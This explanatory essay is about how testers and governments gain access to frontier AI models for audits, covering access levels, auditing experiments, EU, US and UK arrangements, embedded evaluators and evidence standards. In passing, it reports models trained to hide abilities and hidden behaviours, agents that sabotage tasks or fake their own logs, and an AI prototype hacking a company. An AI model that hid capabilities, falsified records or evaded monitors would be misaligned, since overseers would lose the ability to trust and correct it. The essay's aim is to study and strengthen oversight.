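Access to documents, logs and staff is separate from the levels of access to the model, because a tester who has all the company's documents but no access to the model can't query it.

The usual names for these levels of access come from software testing. Black-box access covers only outputs, grey-box access covers some of the system's internals, and white-box access covers the whole system, including the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, data and internal test results.

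Other writers define the access levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as logs, hidden instructions and records of tool use, with no access to the model's internals. A developer that promises a government "grey-box access" could mean any of these, so an agreement should list the specific kinds of access it covers.

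Even black-box access varies. According to Charnock and colleagues, it can include a version of the model without refusal training, unfinished versions from earlier in training, or the model's raw reasoning. Testers also need enough time, because with three weeks or less they usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

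### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued that testers need access to more than a model's outputs to audit it rigorously. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers must guess which ones matter, and no finite number of queries can prove that a failure never happens. Testers who see only outputs also can't study a model separately from its filters. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

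With white-box access, testers can calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of searching by trial and error. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this calculation on an openly downloadable model and then using the resulting text on those two closed models.

Internal access can also give evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor who sees only outputs can look for signs of pandering in conversations. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations which side the user had mentioned, that would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot was not adjusting to it than finding no signs of pandering in the conversations.

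The paper surveys methods and doesn't measure how much more auditors find when they have more access. Three of its 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access. Google argued the opposite in 2021 while lobbying on the EU AI Act, saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Outside testers often still had only black-box access in January 2026, at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

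### What later experiments found

Testers who can see output probabilities can detect small changes to a model cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested one output token at a time and checked whether the average probabilities had shifted. This could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. Without probabilities, testers who suspect that a product has changed have to compare hundreds of answers.

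The evidence on fine-tuning is also encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities. They could not do this reliably, even when they were allowed to train the models. But training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of every such model. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it is a poor way to tell which models are hiding their abilities, but that doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to measure a model's full ability.

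Tests that use internal activations have had mixed results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. It also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

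With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. They used a second AI to write many varied prompts, for example to make the model continue raw text. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four points on models with stronger training against confession.

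The agent often failed to use what the tools found, so a better agent might get more out of internal access. The best black-box tools also needed more control than a chatbot's customers have, such as the ability to choose the first words of the model's reply.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of internal access. It tested *probes*, small classifiers that learn to recognise something from a model's activations, in this case falsehood. It used the probes and a separate language model, Kimi K3, to monitor AI agents for sabotage. With each set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent caught more of the steps after the sabotage began than Kimi K3 did. The largest gap was 25 to 28 percentage points.

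The agent in AuditBench had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the probes in the other study had to detect a kind of behaviour that researchers had already defined. Reading activations may be better suited to the second task.

### Three simulated audits

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues used three simulated audits to compare the value of access with that of more queries and more computing power. Their auditors were also probes, and they measured computing power by the probe's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

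| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Yes/no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Yes/no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
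| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | 1–1,400 for each classifier | 100–3,000 transcripts from each language model |
| Probe size in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The researchers gave access to a model's hidden layers, which lie between its input and output, one at a time, starting from the output end. They trained a probe for every combination of access, queries and size, and ran each combination 64 times.

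In the fairness audit, queries and computing power mattered more than access. A larger probe reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is expected, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose the model outputs yes for half of each group. An auditor who counts the answers for 50 people from each group estimates the gap with a standard error of √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10. Counting more people would reduce that error, but seeing the hidden layers doesn't enlarge the sample.

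The manipulation audit scored the probe by the chance that it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the yes/no prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" alone doesn't show which input produced it.

Averaged over the other settings, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Using more than about 100 queries per model did not help further, and larger probes rarely helped.

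The simulated cheat was careful, substituting a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. When the researchers stopped matching confidence, the raw score alone allowed nearly perfect detection. How much access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how carefully the developer hides the cheating.

In the lie-detection audit, a user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model normally judged that statement correctly. The table shows the largest probe's average score across the four models, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale.

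| What the probe could read | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| Those and one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| Those and all six hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the first hidden layer the researchers opened. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

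### The exchange rate

P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score an auditor can get with access ℓ, n queries and a probe of size p. A *level curve* joins all the combinations with the same score, P(ℓ, n, p) = c, like a contour line on a map. The curve shows how much more of one resource makes up for losing some of another. Where it runs parallel to one resource's axis, more of that resource doesn't improve the score.

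The average scores for lie detection give a rough example. A probe using only the reply text needed 1,800 transcripts to score 0.850. When it also used word probabilities, it scored 0.847 with 560 transcripts, so access to the probabilities cut the data needed for about the same score by more than two-thirds.

On average, no amount of data in the experiment made up for not having access to a hidden layer. With text and probabilities, 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 0.904, below the 0.924 from 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. For Mistral, however, 3,000 transcripts with probabilities (0.883) were about as good as 180 with one hidden layer (0.884), so a company that refused to open that layer could have offered about 17 times as much data instead.

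A regulator could not have known this in advance, because working out the exchange rate requires full access to the model. Goyal and colleagues intend for researchers to trace the curves in controlled settings so that auditors and companies can use the general patterns when they negotiate.

### How far the results reach

The fairness and manipulation audits used artificial data and tiny models, each with five numeric inputs and hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. A real hiring tool is usually much larger and reads messier data. The researchers also trained the probe for manipulated answers on about 1,050 other models whose fake answers they had made themselves. An inspector of a commercial product would rarely have such a set of models.

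The four language models are more realistic, but probes may work even better on larger ones. In *Telling FIBS*, every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. The 3,000 transcripts also covered only about 300 different statements, so more varied data might have helped more than the table suggests.

The scores are a lower bound on what auditors could do, because another method might do better with the same resources. Where access added little, the probe may have used it poorly. However, the published level curves use the best of the 64 runs, chosen on the test data, which inflates the results. For Mistral with reply text only, one such best run scored 0.806, compared with an average of 0.777.

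Lie detection also carried over badly to new kinds of lie, which is a problem for auditors because they don't know in advance which kind to expect. Goyal and colleagues tried their probes on models that denied knowing an answer, chose a wrong option on purpose or misdescribed themselves. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On deliberately wrong options, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data often made detection worse, probably because the probes specialised further in the first kind of lie.

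The study did not test what auditors gain from fine-tuning, reading documents and logs, or interviewing staff. Its auditors also did not adapt their queries to earlier answers, as an attacker would. The study therefore can't show whether those kinds of access are worth providing.

### What this suggests for each kind of testing

None of these studies compared generic with system-specific government testing, so what follows is my inference. Most generic tests average a model's outputs, much like the fairness audit. Testers will therefore probably gain more from extra questions, attempts and computing power than from access to the model's internals. Governments can pay for these without asking for trade secrets, though they still need developers to switch off filters and raise usage limits.

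Measuring the most a model can do is the main exception, because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Developers can offer fine-tuning without handing over the weights, as OpenAI did when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on its own servers. Research on probes needs access to a model's internals, but governments can do much of it on openly downloadable models, which Goyal and colleagues used.

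How much access testers need for a system-specific test depends on what they want to find out. To check whether the shop's refund agent pays the right customers, they need its outputs and the payment records. They need much more to check whether a developer is reporting the model's real answers, because the yes/no prediction alone was useless for this in the simulation. Output probabilities are a good first request because they also help testers notice when the product changes.

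Logs may be easier to get than they seem. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* notes that a business using another company's model typically holds the logs, instructions and tool records itself. An inspector of the refund agent could ask the shop for them without involving the model's developer.

Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the size of the advance in capabilities. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump might call for white-box access and comprehensive documents. This is sensible for dangerous-capability tests, but the simulations suggest that the audit question matters at least as much. A fairness audit of the most powerful model may need only its outputs, while checking a simple hiring tool for faked answers may require access to its hidden layers. Outside testers have to agree on access before they start, whereas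 an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, may be able to ask for more when a result looks odd.

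## How governments get access to models and companies

A government needs either a legal power or the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or to see a released model's weights or logs. EU law includes a power to demand access, while the British and American testing bodies rely mainly on agreements. Since October 2026 a team of outside evaluators has worked inside Anthropic, and a draft US bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

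| | EU law | UK and US agreements | Evaluators inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers access | A decision to check compliance or investigate a large-scale risk | Usually a coming release | The company's invitation |
| What testers get | Up to everything employees get, including weights | Usually the model before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Internal systems and staff, but not customer data or model architecture |
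| Who may refuse | Nobody, if the model is on the EU market | The developer, and in practice the US government | The company |
| What follows refusal | Fines, and in extreme cases removal from the market | No formal penalty | Bad publicity |

### The EU's power to test

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to test general-purpose models without the developer's agreement. *Article 92*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives two grounds for a test. The AI Office may check whether a developer is meeting its obligations, but only if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, without requesting documents first.

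If a developer sends only a short summary of tests showing that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen, the AI Office can ask for the full results. If it finds that the testers made little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, it can then demand access to the model. It could demand access without first asking for test results if the Act's panel of independent scientists warned that the model was already helping people attack power grids. In either case, it must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It may also talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards beforehand, but it doesn't have to.

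Article 92 mentions access through APIs and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the power took effect, also lets the Commission ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, which could include the helpful-only versions that some companies use for internal research.

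Each Commission request for access must specify the technical means and the deadline, which leaves less room to argue about what "grey-box access" means. The Commission can also set minimum response speeds, since a tester who gets one answer a minute can't practically run thousands of questions. The access must suit the purpose of the test, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights to check a copyright policy.

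The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record its tests, as far as this is necessary to protect them. A developer that can read the test questions could train its next model on them or work out which weakness the Commission suspects. Testers can't easily confirm from outside that the logging is off, so running the model on the Commission's own computers would be safer. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure test environments for this kind of work. They will need strong security, because a leading model's weights would be a valuable target for theft.

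### Independent experts and penalties

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection is clearly justified. The Commission normally chooses experts through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

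A developer that refuses access risks a fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports the same ceiling for breaches of the Act's transparency rules.

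Some companies might prefer paying a fine to opening their best model, but the Commission has stronger measures. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said at a press briefing on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before the Commission fines a developer, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach, it can act faster and keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

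A developer can still avoid the power by not selling a model in the EU. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, this excludes the OpenAI prototype that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face breach. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That may be true of a model the developer later sells, but it is harder to argue for one it never meant to release.

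### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Office used one set to ask developers about safety and security, including whether outsiders evaluate their models and how the developers monitor those models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

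In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the companies. Arab48 points out that a request does not establish a breach. There is no public evidence that the Commission has tested a model under Article 92, so it is unclear how well the access rules work when a developer resists.

### The American framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order directs national security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The government then asks developers of models that reach a classified threshold to give it access for up to 30 days before they first release the models to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

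The 30 days improve on the access some testers have had, but still leave little time to design new tests. The framework also covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help make a pathogen but was bad at breaking into networks. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finished the framework on time and that developers were free to decline. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' analysis, objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government could catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments, because their contracts restrict outside work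 and they don't depend on developers for money. Liu also wants published criteria for trusted partners, which the order lacks.

### Is it a licence?

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

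The framework has no penalty for a developer that refuses a request, and export controls are a separate power. But a company that has watched the government take a rival's best models off the market will hesitate to treat the next request as optional. Developers may therefore face much of the burden of licensing without its protections. A formal licence would normally come with published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, whereas the threshold here is secret.

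Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill before Congress, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

### The dispute over British access

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

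According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, though the UK government played down its effect. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model. Earlier that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that it had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. That testing fits the official's account only if the Americans had already finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra, or if the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

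In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit described this as a reversal of the American policy. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

The only model Narayan named in the announcement, according to The Indian Express, was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The September request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the announcement doesn't show that AISI received Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

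The dispute showed that the US government could interrupt AISI's access under voluntary agreements, even though AISI had good relations with both companies. The EU's legal power would not necessarily have prevented this. If the US government barred a company from sharing a model abroad while the EU demanded access, the company could comply with both by keeping the model off the EU market.

### Evaluators inside the company

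On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that they would get desks, badges and access to training and safety procedures, and could publish key findings on risks and incidents without Anthropic's editorial control. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea within hours. A month later, Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* that OpenAI had not yet presented a plan of its own.

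At the end of September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator who checks whether their companies' safety controls work. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the agreement is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

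Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

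Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR must also keep its evaluation team separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

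Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or settled how to fund them.

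### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants. Federal regulation 10 CFR 50.70 requires plants to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not announce an inspector's presence unless the inspector asks them to, a rule with much the same purpose as the EU's power to have logging switched off. Inspectors normally spend no more than seven years at one site, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

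METR's team has a desk and access similar to a nuclear inspector's, but it is there because Anthropic invited it. A nuclear operator cannot choose its inspectors or send them away, and the agency that employs them can order the plant to shut down. That agency has also reviewed the reactor's design before licensing it, whereas METR's evaluators do not normally see the architecture of the models they assess.

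Anthropic prefers to compare its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell writes, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had the same problem.

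### Proposals to make it law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for federal legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closer to the nuclear model because the evaluators inside each company would work for the government. According to Transformer, most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

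Anthropic has also shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a system in which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer. The evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours.

The government could act on such a report only if the risk were foreseeable and near-term, and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so a state could lose the right to ask for more outside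 evaluation.

The two drafts would give evaluators different freedom to report worrying results. An official working inside a company could pass them straight to colleagues with power over the company, but a registered private evaluator could report to those officials only about risks on the bill's list, at least under the reporting duty that Baker Botts describes.

### Closeness and capture

Regulators use the word *capture* when inspectors come to serve the interests of the industry they inspect. This can happen without bribery, because an evaluator may want the next contract, hope for a job at the company, or start to see problems as the company's staff do.

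Embedded evaluators are especially exposed to this because the company can end their access. The companies also choose who reviews them. Before the October announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic later became more flexible, and under the final terms it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

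METR is better protected from conflicts of interest than most evaluators would be. It takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and funding from public bodies, including AISI. Faculty is less protected because its parent company earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it is investing in evaluation together with the developer it will evaluate. Faculty may still do honest work, but a government should not give its conclusions the same weight as METR's without seeing the evidence behind them.

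Working from outside a company also limits what testers can learn. METR learned how close Anthropic's research speed-up was to a factor of two only because it could read the company's private risk report, which a tester with only API access would not have seen. An outsider has to know what to ask for, whereas someone inside can hear an engineer mention a strange result at lunch.

The EU's rules on experts show how hard it is to find people who are both independent and knowledgeable. METR works with several developers and has binding agreements with Anthropic, and the Commission would have to consider such contracts before appointing it. The rule counts against the people who know most about how these companies work, though it does not bar METR outright. Using government employees would avoid this problem, but governments would have to pay enough to keep them, and company staff may speak less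 freely to someone whose colleagues can fine their employer.

Evaluators embedded in a company may come to favour it, but at present this is probably a smaller risk than the government knowing too little about the company's systems, provided the government does not rely on embedded evaluators alone. They can find out where to look for problems, and a body the company did not choose can repeat the most important tests.

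### Which tests each route suits

Generic testing requires access to models from many developers, so that testers can run the same tasks on each one soon after it appears. Voluntary agreements suit this best because testers don't have to draft a legal decision for each model. But companies and governments can still withhold the strongest models, which would make AISI's trend in cyber capabilities understate progress.

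The American framework provides access to unreleased models, but its contribution to generic testing is limited. Its results could show how fast models' hacking abilities are growing, but they don't cover chemistry or biology, and they are classified, so other governments can't use them to check or improve their own tests.

Article 92 is best suited to model-level tests when a regulator doubts a developer's account of a model. With the weights and enough time, the Commission's testers could fine-tune the model and check whether it lacks a capability, as the developer claims. Article 92 is less useful for products like the shop's refund agent, because national authorities supervise most systems that other companies build on a model.

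Embedded evaluators are most useful for system-specific questions. They can check whether the version that testers received is the one on sale, notice when someone loosens a filter, and examine agents that only employees use. If evaluators had been working inside OpenAI in July, they might have followed up the first security warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. They are less useful for comparing companies, because confidentiality rules prevent teams from sharing detailed findings with each other. They can still improve generic testing by telling other testers, in general terms, which kinds of failure to look for.

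Agreements also work better when refusing has consequences. When the Commission talks to a developer informally, both sides know it could demand the model later. AISI has no such power, so if a developer declines, AISI has to wait for the release and test the version customers get. It may never get to test a model that stays inside the company.

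## What counts as evidence, and who can check it

A tester with good access still has to convince a regulator who saw none of the testing. If a developer claims that its new model can't help a novice make a chemical weapon, the regulator might get anything from a one-line assurance to the results of a test that outsiders designed and ran.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table starts with the evidence that requires the most trust.

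| Evidence | What the regulator still has to take on trust |
|---|---|
| The developer's statement | That the company tested the model, tested it well and describes the result fairly |
| The developer's test report | That it left out no bad runs and followed the method it describes |
| Raw logs | That the logs are complete and genuine |
| The developer's test, rerun by outsiders | That the test measures the right thing, and that the developer supplied the right model |
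| A test that outsiders designed and ran | That the developer supplied the right model, and that the outsiders are competent and independent |

A statement can be true but misleading, as Anthropic's public statement about its research speed-up was. A test report adds numbers, but the developer chooses which runs to include. Logs make that choice harder to hide if the developer hands over all of them, which OpenAI at first did not do in the Hugging Face inquiry. Even a complete log can be wrong, because agents can fake their own records, as some did in that case.

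Outsiders can rerun a developer's test to check whether the developer reported the result correctly, but if the test is bad, they will get the same bad answer. Rerunning is easiest for generic tests, where everyone can use the same questions. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as testing moves from a model to a system and then to several agents working together. Singapore and South Korea ran into this variation in their joint test of agents.

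Evidence that needs less trust isn't always more informative. A regulator may learn more about a shop's refund agent from the shop's logs of a million real conversations than from 300 conversations that an outside tester made up. A regulator can also combine developer and outside evidence by collecting all the developer's test reports and having outsiders rerun a random sample. If the developer has misreported 20 of 100 tests, outsiders who rerun ten have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If the developer has misreported only two, the chance falls to about 19%. Sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread misreporting, but it will usually miss a single misreported result.

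### Audit cards

Readers can't judge a test without knowing how the testers worked. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of facts for testers to publish, either as a separate document or within an existing report. Testers should justify their methods throughout, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings. They should also report six things:

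- who the auditors are, because their expertise and background affect how far readers can trust them
- what they tested, for what purpose, and which changes would make the result out of date
- how they tested it and what the scores mean
- what access, time, money and computing power they had, because a short test with little access can miss a lot
- who chose and paid them, because this may give them a reason to please the developer
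- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can report mistakes

The researchers scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers examined, but 0.35 for the testers' access and 0.15 for how the company chose and paid them. Twelve reports described the testers' expertise, and three described their background. AISI's reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were among the most thorough, yet both scored zero on selection and payment. The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a report on a badly run test could still score well.

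An audit card is itself a statement, so readers have to trust it. But a specific claim, such as "we had three weeks and no fine-tuning", is easier to disprove than a general assurance and helps readers see how little a clean result may mean.

Testers should also report how much chance could have affected a score. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by the international testing network, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

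### Reviewing a company against its own framework

By May 2025, twelve leading AI companies had published a *safety framework*, a plan for keeping the risks of their models acceptable, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025). Their paper *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* proposes that an independent reviewer check whether each company follows its framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews.

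A reviewer can turn each promise into a list of checks. If a company promises to test every model for chemical weapons skills before release, the reviewer can look for a dated test report, find out who approved the release and ask the staff involved what happened. The evidence can include organisation charts, internal reports, interviews and the company's code.

Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of such a review. In the smallest, a big accounting firm reads documents about how a company organises itself, and the company announces that a review took place. In the fullest, accountants and subject experts also examine technical systems every 12 months. The company publishes a summary, gives key outsiders the detailed results and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas. The smallest version would give a regulator almost no information, because the announcement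 doesn't include the result.

Reviews also have drawbacks. Staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from their managers, but they may censor themselves. Reviewers can also leak what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

The bigger weakness is that a company can pass easily by promising little. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance from *adequacy*, which is whether the framework would control the risk if the company followed it. A regulator needs to know both, but it may learn neither from the White House accord of September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, a committee of each company's board oversees the auditors' reports, and no federal agency supervises compliance.

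### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
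| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several key systems with all safeguards removed, samples of logs and training data, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, all training data, detailed logs, and any process or person the auditor asks for | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
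| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering, hardware samples to take apart, and inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly believes what the company says and might conclude that a three-week test found no sign that the model helps with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, someone other than the company has to fund the audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. AAL-4 is meant for cases where each side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement between the US and China.

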